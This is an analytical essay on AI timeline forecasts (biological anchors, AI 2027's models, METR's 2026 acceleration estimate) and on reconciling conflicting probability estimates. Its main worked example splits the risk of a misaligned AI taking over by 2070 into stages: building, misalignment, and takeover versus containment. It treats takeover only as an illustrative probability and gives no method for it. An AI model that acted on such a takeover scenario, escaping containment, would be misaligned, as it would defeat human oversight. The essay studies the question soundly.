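AI researchers' forecasts have recently tended to be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This makes 2047 look more believable than 2116, but nobody could have worked that out in 2023 from the gap between the two dates alone.

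### Biological anchors and semi-informative priors

Two earlier reports for Open Philanthropy reached very different answers without asking a panel of experts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using biology as a guide. A brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. All the animal brains in evolutionary history come to something like 10⁴¹. Cotra spread her probability over these anchors and several in between.
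2. Reduce the requirement each year, because researchers find more efficient algorithms.
3. Multiply the largest budget a project might have by the amount of computation a dollar buys, and extend both trends into the future.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that such a project could afford.

This gave a probability of about 50% by the early 2050s and about 80% by 2100.

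In a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long people had tried and failed to build it. In the simplest version, every year since 1956, when AI research became a field, is a failed trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1 in (300 + *n*). By 2020 there had been about 64 failures, so the chance of success over the following 16 years was 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Davidson also counted growth in researchers and computing power as trials. These had grown much faster than the number of years elapsed, which helped to raise his central estimate to 8% by 2036. His estimate for 2100 was 20%.

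The two results for 2100 differ by a factor of four, but they don't contradict each other. Davidson deliberately left out most of the evidence that Cotra used, such as the falling price of computation and comparisons with the brain. His figure was a starting point to adjust using that evidence, so someone could accept 20% on Davidson's limited information and 80% after reading Cotra's report. The two estimates were also for slightly different events, since AI might transform the world without matching people at everything.

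Even the earlier of the two forecasts now looks too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from recent progress at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year. She now argues from the measured effect of AI on AI research, which nobody could observe in 2020.

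### Ten stages to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for a contest whose judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that could learn nearly every economically or strategically valuable task, quickly and at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems would have to be in use at scale by 2043, and listed ten things that would all have to happen first.

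| Stage | Probability, given earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
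| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The result was much lower than they had intuitively expected, and they said they had themselves been wrong until recently. They had two conflicting estimates of the same quantity and kept the one from the ten stages.

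They also expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and acknowledged that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered the charge that they had overlooked other routes by saying that their stages were generic and didn't assume any particular algorithm. They did assume that the AI would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories, and defended that assumption over many pages. They explained that a world on its way to AGI would build factories and power plants much faster than today's, so they had raised those conditional probabilities. But such a world would also have a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, so some of their other conditional probabilities were lower than the unconditional ones.

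These are good replies to the general objection. Reluctance to give high probabilities doesn't explain the result either, because reversing the one-fifth habit would lower it from 0.4% to about 0.3%. The argument depends mostly on three figures, 40%, 16% and 46%. If those three stages were certain, the other seven would give a probability of 14%, within the judges' range.

The 16% and the 46% both depend on how much computation an AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their guide and estimated that it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure in the example above. They thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by no more than about a factor of 100 within 15 years. Even after that improvement, an AGI could run as cheaply as a brain only if it needed about 1,000 times less computation.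 The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* records an objection from Daniel Kokotajlo, the Carlsmith reviewer who gave 65%. He pointed out that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 used, and thought this was "way off".

If Kokotajlo is right, the same mistake lowered the probabilities of two stages. Setting both to 100% raises the final estimate from 0.4% to 5.4%. This criticism is more useful than objecting to the number of stages, because it identifies a quantity people can measure as AI systems improve.

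The first two stages also look much more likely than they did in 2023. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Anyone who accepts that would put the chance of finding the algorithms by 2043 well above 60%. The 40% for fast learning came from a worry that developers might not be able to compress the years of trial and feedback that people need to learn many skills. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows that, in software engineering at least, AI has learned to complete very large jobs when the results are easy to check. This is weaker evidence about jobs where good feedback is slow or expensive.

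Raising the first two stages to 90% each, on top of the change for computation, gives 18%. The remaining reduction comes from the robots and the five possible derailments, which multiply to 23%. Forecasts of AI for white-collar work provide little evidence about robots, and Lifland and colleagues assume in theirs that no one deliberately slows AI down much. Someone could therefore expect extraordinary AI by 2028 and still give less than a 50% chance to transformative AGI by 2043 as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it. To get below 1% again, someone would have to be much more pessimistic about robots, wars or regulation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were.

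### The two models behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on it. A supporting paper used two models to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding work the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

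The time-horizon model starts from a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long tasks take human professionals and finds the task length, called the time horizon, at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. In early 2025 the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. The forecasters each chose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need and estimated when AI would reach it. Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

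The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If a working year is 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months each. But the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, 16.3 doublings take 37 months, and even an infinite number would take 45. Both models then shortened these times further to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

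The gaps model begins with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human score, then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold, and finally added separate periods for the remaining differences between test tasks and real work, such as more complex software. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 for the time-horizon model and December 2028 for the gaps model.

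titotal, the commenter who had discussed Carlsmith's premises with Lifland in 2022, is a computational physicist. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that the two models were not separate, because the gaps model contains a version of the time-horizon model and passes its results through the same calculation of research speed-ups. In titotal's reconstruction, the time-horizon step takes about 18 months of the gaps model, and the later steps take about 24.

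titotal also criticised the use of RE-Bench. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a maximum of 2.0, well above the best human score of 1.5. They reported that the maximum hardly mattered, having tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. Nor did the fitted curve feed into the simulation, which used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. They replied that the curve had informed those dates, but agreed that they should have explained this better.

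titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if a forecaster may give plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. One reaches both forecasters' thresholds by mid-2026. A simple extension of METR's long-run trend reaches Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, and a curve that levels off never reaches either. These differences are several times larger than the 16 months between the two published models.

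The choice of tasks can also change the data. In 2026 Redwood Research estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on programming tasks with easily checked results than on METR's task set. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the original rate.

The most important discovery was an error in the code. The forecasters thought that AI was already making AI research about 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it about 8.5 times as fast. For the point halfway between the two, the program used the geometric mean of those numbers, 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1 and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.9. titotal found a symptom of the error by running the calculation backwards. The result implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, although the forecasters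 believed that AI had slightly sped it up.

Correcting the error moved the time-horizon model's median nine months later. Together with other corrections and improvements, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, later than the gaps model's original date. Comparing the two models could not have exposed the error, because both contained it.

The *Response* still defends curves that grow faster than exponentially. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures length by human working time. No exponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time, so the trend must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. This is a good reason to expect the trend to speed up eventually, but it doesn't establish that this will happen early enough to affect a forecast for 2027.

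In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one that does not use RE-Bench. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated.

### Three routes that agreed

The new model forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated its arrival in three ways. One used time horizons as before. Another used the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The forecasters estimated the company's revenue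 when the Automated Coder arrived and worked out the capability this implied.

Their preferred method used coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI has no effect, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months, and thought the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This simple version gives May 2028. The full model allows for further acceleration and gives a somewhat earlier date.

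The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results in advance. A fourth method also gave similar dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

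The three main methods (time horizons, revenue and uplift) were less independent than their names suggest. Each used a different way to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, but the same model then calculated how quickly AI would reach that capability. If the model's growth rate was too low, all three dates would be too late. One person also supplied the inputs for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

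Comparing *AI 2027* with events depended less on the model because it used measured progress. The comparison suggested a slightly earlier date, so Kokotajlo made his forecast one month earlier.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast substantially. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

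As of November 10, 2026, all of them expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. It is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. Before the revision, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others expected it later.

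| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Main model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

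The main model's date becomes later if simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because this implies slower growth than is typical of simulations that meet only the November condition. Lifland and colleagues also mention a simple model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, assuming that AI can keep accelerating its own software research without more hardware.

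As before, the methods mostly agree, but they also have a lot in common. The one based on research judgement is a simplified version of the main model. Most of the others use data from Anthropic, and the main model's new date depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for reasons that won't last, most of these dates would be too early.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. What remains is still strong evidence against the August forecast, since even a speed-up well below 1.7 would have been higher than the model predicted.

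Cotra offers a partial check by estimating the uplift to researchers' labour in two ways. AI improves through better algorithms and more training computation. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so this requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because the easiest improvements go first. The second estimate, from informal reports by Anthropic's staff, is about 12 times.

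One of these figures comes from test scores and the other from people's impressions of their own work, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of one model. But Cotra thinks the true figure could be substantially more or less than 10, so many other answers from the staff would also have seemed to agree with it.

### Gaps and later revisions

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again within 19 months.

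| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| About December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change from late 2029 to mid-2028 and a shift of similar size in Lifland's forecast. The superhuman coder is only somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder, so the difference between the two milestones doesn't explain the reversal.

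The gap between methods was a poor predictor of how much the forecasts later changed. In April 2025 the two *AI 2027* models were 16 months apart, and corrections then moved one of them by 27 months. In August 2026 the methods agreed closely, shortly before one of the largest revisions. In the 2022 survey, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were 104 years apart. The tasks forecast then changed by 13 years and the occupations forecast by 48.

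The disagreements didn't reliably predict the direction of later revisions either. The time-horizon model's date moved towards the gaps model's later date, and then past it. In the surveys, the date for occupations moved 26 years further from the earlier date for tasks between 2016 and 2022, then moved towards it between 2022 and 2023. Three cases are too few to establish a rule. In the two modelling cases, though, the revision came largely from something both sides of the comparison shared, first the calculation of research speed-ups and later the model's estimate of how fast AI was improving.

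In August 2026, differences between forecasters gave a better warning of uncertainty than differences between one forecaster's methods. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three used the same model, but they chose different inputs and adjusted differently for what it left out, so their earliest and latest medians were 26 months apart. Kokotajlo's own three methods gave nearly the same date.

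## Tracing a disagreement to its source and reconciling it

Reconciliation means turning conflicting estimates of one quantity into a single coherent set of credences. A forecaster can always do this by arithmetic, for example by averaging, but she learns more if she first finds out which of her beliefs conflict. Suppose she estimates the risk of an AI takeover by 2070 in two ways, with made-up figures. One route lists what a takeover requires:

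- an 80% chance that companies build a powerful enough AI
- a 50% chance that it is misaligned, if they build it
- a 20% chance that it takes over, if it is misaligned

These multiply to 8%. A week later she lists ways to avoid a takeover:

- a 20% chance that nobody builds the AI
- a 40% chance that it is aligned, if somebody does
- a 60% chance that it is contained, if it is misaligned

A takeover happens only if all three of these fail, so the survival route gives a risk of 80% × 60% × 40% = 19.2%, which is 2.4 times the estimate from the catastrophe route.

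### Checking what the words mean

The gap may not be a real disagreement, so she should check that both routes use the same deadline and that each pair of opposites covers every possibility. "Contained" is the word most likely to cause trouble. If she meant only that people stop an AI that tries to take over, she left out misaligned AI that never tries. She might give 20% to a takeover, 60% to people stopping an attempt and 20% to the AI never trying. Those figures add up to 100%, so they don't conflict. Including the missing way to survive lowers the survival route's risk to 80% × 60% × 20% = 9.6%.

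Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe a real conflict that came from one word. A US agency was deciding how to regulate nuclear waste and asked a senior official to compare different kinds of harm. He considered one death as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and the birth of one "sub-normal" child as bad as two deaths. Together these judgments imply that one such birth is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when he compared the two directly, he put the number of cases at 1.1. He had been thinking about population growth when he compared sterility with death, and about personal anguish when he compared it with the birth. Once he considered both aspects in every comparison, he resolved the conflict fairly easily.

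### Comparing the routes event by event

Suppose the forecaster did mean "contained" to cover every way misaligned AI fails to take over. She can then write both routes in terms of the same events, using the complement rule to turn each chance of safety into a chance of failure.

| Event | Catastrophe route | Survival route | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build the AI | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| It is misaligned, if built | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
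| It takes over, if misaligned | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| All three | 8% | 19.2% | 2.4 |

The routes' estimates match on whether companies will build the AI, differ slightly on alignment, and differ a lot on containment. Because the ratios between the estimates multiply, their logarithms add, and containment accounts for log 2 / log 2.4 = 79% of the gap.

Percentage points are less convenient here because each figure's share of the gap depends on which one she changes first. If she starts from the catastrophe route and changes the alignment figure first, the risk rises from 8% to 9.6%, and containment accounts for the remaining 9.6 points, or 86% of the gap. If she changes the containment figure first, the risk rises to 16%, so containment accounts for 8 points, or 71% of the gap. On a log scale, containment's share is the same in either order.

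### Solving for the number that would close the gap

She can also change one number at a time and calculate what it would have to be for the two routes to agree.

| Event | To raise the catastrophe route to 19.2% | To lower the survival route to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build the AI | 80% → 192% | 80% → 33% |
| It is misaligned, if built | 50% → 120% | 60% → 25% |
| It takes over, if misaligned | 20% → 48% | 40% → 17% |

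Two of the values are above 100%, so changing the building or alignment figure alone could not bring the catastrophe route up to 19.2%. To bring the survival route down by changing only the alignment figure, she would have to believe that alignment has a 75% chance of success, although she never gave it more than 50%. The changes to the takeover figure are at least possible, so she can ask herself whether she believes that people would contain a misaligned AI 83% of the time or only 52%.

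To answer, she has to think about how containment would happen. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a smaller incident that alerts people to the danger. She gives containment an 80% chance with such a warning and a 40% chance without one. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of containment is 50% × 80% + 50% × 40% = 60%, the same as in her survival route.

Her 20% for a takeover is also her estimate for futures with a warning, so she was probably assuming a warning when she worked through the catastrophe route. If she still expects one only half the time, she should replace the 20% with 40%. She may have no similar explanation for the smaller disagreement about alignment. If she settles on 55% for misalignment, her risk is 80% × 55% × 40% = 17.6%, much closer to the survival route's answer than to the catastrophe route's.

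Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, call this step the "extension of the conversation". The forecaster brings in an event she wasn't originally asked about, here the warning, because it gives her another way to calculate a number she already has.

### The nearest coherent credences

If she can't find a reason to prefer one number to the other, she can look for the coherent credences nearest to the ones she gave. If the AI is misaligned, either it takes over or it is contained, so those two probabilities should add up to 100%. Hers were 20% and 60%, which add up to only 80%. Adding 10 points to each gives the nearest coherent pair, 30% and 70%.

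This change reduces her total squared error whatever happens. That error is the sum of the squared differences between her probability for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Takeover and containment | Total error if the AI takes over | Total error if it is contained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

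The error falls by 0.02 in both cases for a geometric reason. Each pair of probabilities is a point on a graph, with takeover on one axis and containment on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Her original pair, (0.2, 0.6), is off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.3, 0.7), where a perpendicular from her original pair meets it. Moving to that point is called a projection. By Pythagoras's theorem, it reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

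The same method turns her 50% for misalignment and 40% for alignment into 55% and 45%. Her figures for whether companies build the AI already add up to 100%. The reconciled risk is therefore 80% × 55% × 30% = 13.2%.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for squared error. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that he distinguished two senses of coherence, one that rules out a guaranteed loss from betting and another that rules out a rival set of forecasts certain to have a lower squared error.

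Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended this to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. They proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty however events turn out, and that no alternative does this for a coherent set. Their proof treats the credences as a point in a space with one dimension for each event. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, and projecting an incoherent point onto that region brings it closer to every outcome.

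The benefit and size of the adjustment depend on the scoring rule. Absolute error isn't proper, because someone who believes 60% expects a smaller error if she says 65%. Under this rule, the forecaster's total error would be 1.4 after a takeover and 0.6 after containment, with or without the adjustment, so she would gain nothing by adjusting. The logarithmic score is proper but measures distance differently. Under it, the nearest coherent pair is about 29% and 71%, and the same calculation for alignment gives a risk of 12.8%.

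### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem applies to the total penalty, so individual credences can become less accurate. If the AI is contained, raising the takeover figure from 20% to 30% increases its squared error from 0.04 to 0.09. The total penalty falls only because the containment figure's squared error decreases by more than that.

The result also depends on which credences the forecaster includes. If she ignores the components and reconciles only the two totals (an 8% chance of a takeover and an 80.8% chance of avoiding one), she gets a 13.6% chance of a takeover instead of 13.2%. Both calculations use squared error and remove the contradiction.

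The theorem also doesn't show which number was wrong. Only coherent pairs with a takeover figure between about 29% and 32% are certain to have a lower squared error than her original pair. The pair she reached by thinking about warnings, 40% and 60%, is outside that range, and its total squared error would be larger than the original pair's if the AI is contained (0.32 compared with 0.20). That is no reason to reject it, because she had a good reason to think a takeover more likely than 30%. Projection is most useful when she has no better way to choose a coherent pair.

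In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent. The researchers replaced each student's estimates with the nearest coherent set and found that this reliably reduced the squared error. If they also measured "nearest" by squared distance, the theorem guaranteed that the error would fall, so how much it fell would be more informative than the fact that it fell.

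When Paleka and colleagues made language models' forecasts more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee covers the whole set of answers. They kept only the adjusted answer to each original question, and that answer could get worse even if the set as a whole improved.

### Credences as imprecise measurements

The statistician Leonard Savage complained that a person can usually remove an inconsistency in many ways, "among which the theory gives no guidance for choosing". Lindley, Tversky and Brown tried to supply that guidance by comparing a forecaster to a surveyor. A surveyor's measured angles and distances never fit together exactly, so he adjusts them until they do. Lindley and colleagues likewise treated a person's stated credences as imprecise measurements of an underlying coherent set. They recommended choosing the coherent set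 with the smallest sum of squared adjustments.

If every credence is equally precise, this is the same projection as before. But the method also lets a forecaster adjust her firmest numbers least. Lindley and colleagues asked a person to give a range around each probability and used its width to measure imprecision. Suppose our forecaster thinks her 20% for a takeover could be wrong by 5 points and her 60% for containment by 15. The adjustments should be proportional to the squares of those margins, a ratio of 1 to 9. Of the 20 points missing from 100%, takeover gets 2 and containment gets 18, which makes them 22% and 78%. With 55% for misalignment, her risk is 9.7%. If the two margins were swapped, takeover would be 38% and containment 62%, and her risk would be 16.7%.

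The method can also combine a direct estimate with a decomposition. In one example, a man gives himself a 35% chance of dying of cancer, but also a 40% chance of developing cancer and a 70% chance of dying from it if he does, which multiply to 28%. If all three numbers are equally precise, the reconciled estimate is 31%. This is closer to the product than to the direct estimate because the product is more precise. An error in one factor shrinks when it is multiplied by the other factor, which is less than 1. If each of the three numbers is typically off by 5 percentage points, the product is typically off by only about 4.

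That argument would favour decomposition for AI risk too, but it assumes that a direct estimate is off by as many percentage points as each component. Someone who directly estimates a 2% risk is unlikely to mean 2% plus or minus 5 points. Lindley and colleagues suggest working with log odds when probabilities are small.

Correlation between the errors affects the reliability of the reconciled estimate more than its value. In another example, a person gives a 70% chance of a major energy crisis within ten years, but arrives at 65% after considering whether better solar power will arrive. The reconciled figure is 67%. If the errors in the estimates are independent, its precision (one divided by the variance) is three times that of the original 70%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is still 67%, but its precision is only 1.5 times that of the original. Our forecaster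 used the same 80% for building the AI in both routes, so reconciling them doesn't make that number more reliable.

Lindley and colleagues also considered an observer who hears someone else's incoherent probabilities and wants to improve his own. If she gives 60% for an event and 30% for its opposite, reconciling her numbers gives 65%. In one of their calculations, an observer who starts at 50% and thinks she is a good forecaster ends up at 77%. He treats her numbers as evidence, since a good forecaster is more likely to give them when the event is going to happen. To do this, he needs to know what she tends to say before events that happen and before events that don't. A weather forecaster's record can show this, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

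Both methods require further judgements, about precision or about the forecaster's skill, and those judgements can also be incoherent. Lindley and colleagues accepted that one has to assume coherence at some point, or the process would never end. They also considered telling people to fix their inconsistencies however they like. This often works, but they thought a model at least shows what information is needed.

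### Several estimates on purpose

Lindley and Brown, a decision analyst, thought analysts should deliberately look for such conflicts by estimating one quantity in several ways, an approach they later called plural analysis. Analysts often ask for only as many numbers as one model needs, so a contradiction can't appear. Lindley and Brown considered this worse than the common-sense practice of approaching a problem from several directions.

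One of their examples is a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe in November 1977. He could multiply the figure from a detailed March 1976 study by the growth since then, or divide a reliable count for one part of Poland by that part's share of the total. These and other methods gave quite different answers, which supported different defence decisions.

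Brown faced the same problem when he helped the US Federal Energy Administration estimate energy demand. To estimate how much energy schools in the Northwest used for lighting, for example, his team could multiply the number of students by the bulbs per student, the hours of use and the average wattage. They could also update a 1968 study or adjust a survey of schools in Washington, D.C. The team had up to a dozen methods for each quantity, and the results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more even when each method looked reliable. In the past, analysts had often published the estimate that seemed best and suppressed the others.

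Another option was to average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The standard formula for the precision of such an average doesn't account for how far apart the estimates are. It combines 100 ± 10 and 102 ± 10 into 101 ± 7, and 100 ± 10 and 300 ± 10 into 200 ± 7. The gap in the second pair should make an analyst doubt both estimates, but the combined answer has a smaller margin of error than either. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, recommended replacing the usual normal distributions with *t*-distributions, which give large errors a higher probability. Two estimates that are far apart can then leave a wide range of plausible answers.

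Brown and Lindley also rejected always trusting the more elaborate model when it conflicts with a simple judgement, because the model may need numbers that a person has no experience of estimating. They suggested giving more weight to numbers that a person expects to change little on further reflection, though they had not yet worked out a procedure for this. By that standard, a forecaster choosing between her direct estimate of AI risk and a product of six conditional probabilities might trust whichever she expects to revise less.

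Plural analysis is easier with energy than with AI. The energy estimates drew on separate surveys, censuses and engineering studies, so most of their errors had different sources. When one person decomposes AI risk in several ways, the estimates don't have that variety of sources.

### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Software can run far more of these comparisons than a person would have patience for. Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on language models, and two of them use the chain rule, one for two events and one for three.

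OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the two-event chain rule by more than the permitted margin on 41% of questions based on prediction markets and 66% of those based on news articles. For chains of three events, the rates were 30% and 54%. The model also failed more than half of the checks that asked the same question in different words, so not all of these failures came from trouble with conditional probabilities.

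Chain-rule checks catch a kind of bad forecaster that simpler checks miss. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the simpler checks, because its answer stays the same when a question is reworded and its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It fails the chain-rule check because it gives 50% to two events happening together, while its probabilities for the first event and for the second given the first multiply to 25%.

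The betting score that Paleka and colleagues use can also help locate a conflict. Our forecaster's 50% for misalignment and 40% for alignment score about 0.01, just enough to count as a failure. Her 20% for a takeover and 60% for containment score about 0.049, so by this check too, containment is the main problem.

### AI systems that settle disagreements

Finding a conflict is easier than resolving it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents research a question separately and each give a probability. Individual forecasts were unstable because an agent might miss an important fact or rely too heavily on the wrong historical average.

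The researchers had a language model read all the forecasts and produce a final one. This was substantially less accurate than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervising agent that looks for points on which the other agents disagree and searches for evidence to settle them, for example by looking up how often similar events have happened or checking a fact that one agent relied on. The complete system matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions.

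The supervisor does roughly what our forecaster did when she traced her disagreement to warnings, except that it can often look up the answer. A search can show whether a company has announced a product, but not how often people contain misaligned AI powerful enough to take over. To estimate that, a supervisor would have to weigh arguments, which is closer to the task at which the language model did worse than an average.

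Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge towards 50%, and give the example of a model answering 60% when the right answer is 85%. Their system corrects for this by pushing its final probability away from 50%. This correction doesn't work if it is applied only after multiplying a chain of stages. Six stages with a true probability of 85% each have a 38% chance of all happening, but six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%, and pushing that away from 50% would make it even lower. Anyone using such a model for a decomposition should instead correct each stage before multiplying.

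AI forecasters already reason this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave a 7% chance, citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". The obstacles it listed were the biology of more than 200 viruses, a tight development schedule, low public adoption, and the difficulty of measuring the result.

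The system didn't give separate probabilities for the four requirements, so nobody can check whether they multiply to 7%. Four 50% chances would give 6.25%, which is close enough to raise the worry about middling probabilities but doesn't show that the system used them. The last requirement also changes the question from whether colds halve to whether anyone can prove it, since poor records could prevent proof of a real reduction. If the other three requirements multiplied to 14% and measurement had a 50% chance, the answer would be 7% for a proven reduction and 14% for a real one.

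A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The two AI systems disagreed more about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. That gap is nearly as large as the one between our forecaster's two routes, but Astral Codex Ten reports only the totals. To trace it, someone would have to ask both systems about the same events, such as whether the two governments start negotiating, whether they agree on limits if they do, and whether the checks are ready in time.

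## How much trust the estimates keep

Some estimates still disagree after a forecaster has checked every definition and compared every component. How far she should trust them depends partly on whether people who split a question into parts usually get closer to the truth than people who answer it directly. Researchers have mostly tested this on quantities they could look up.

### Quantities with known answers

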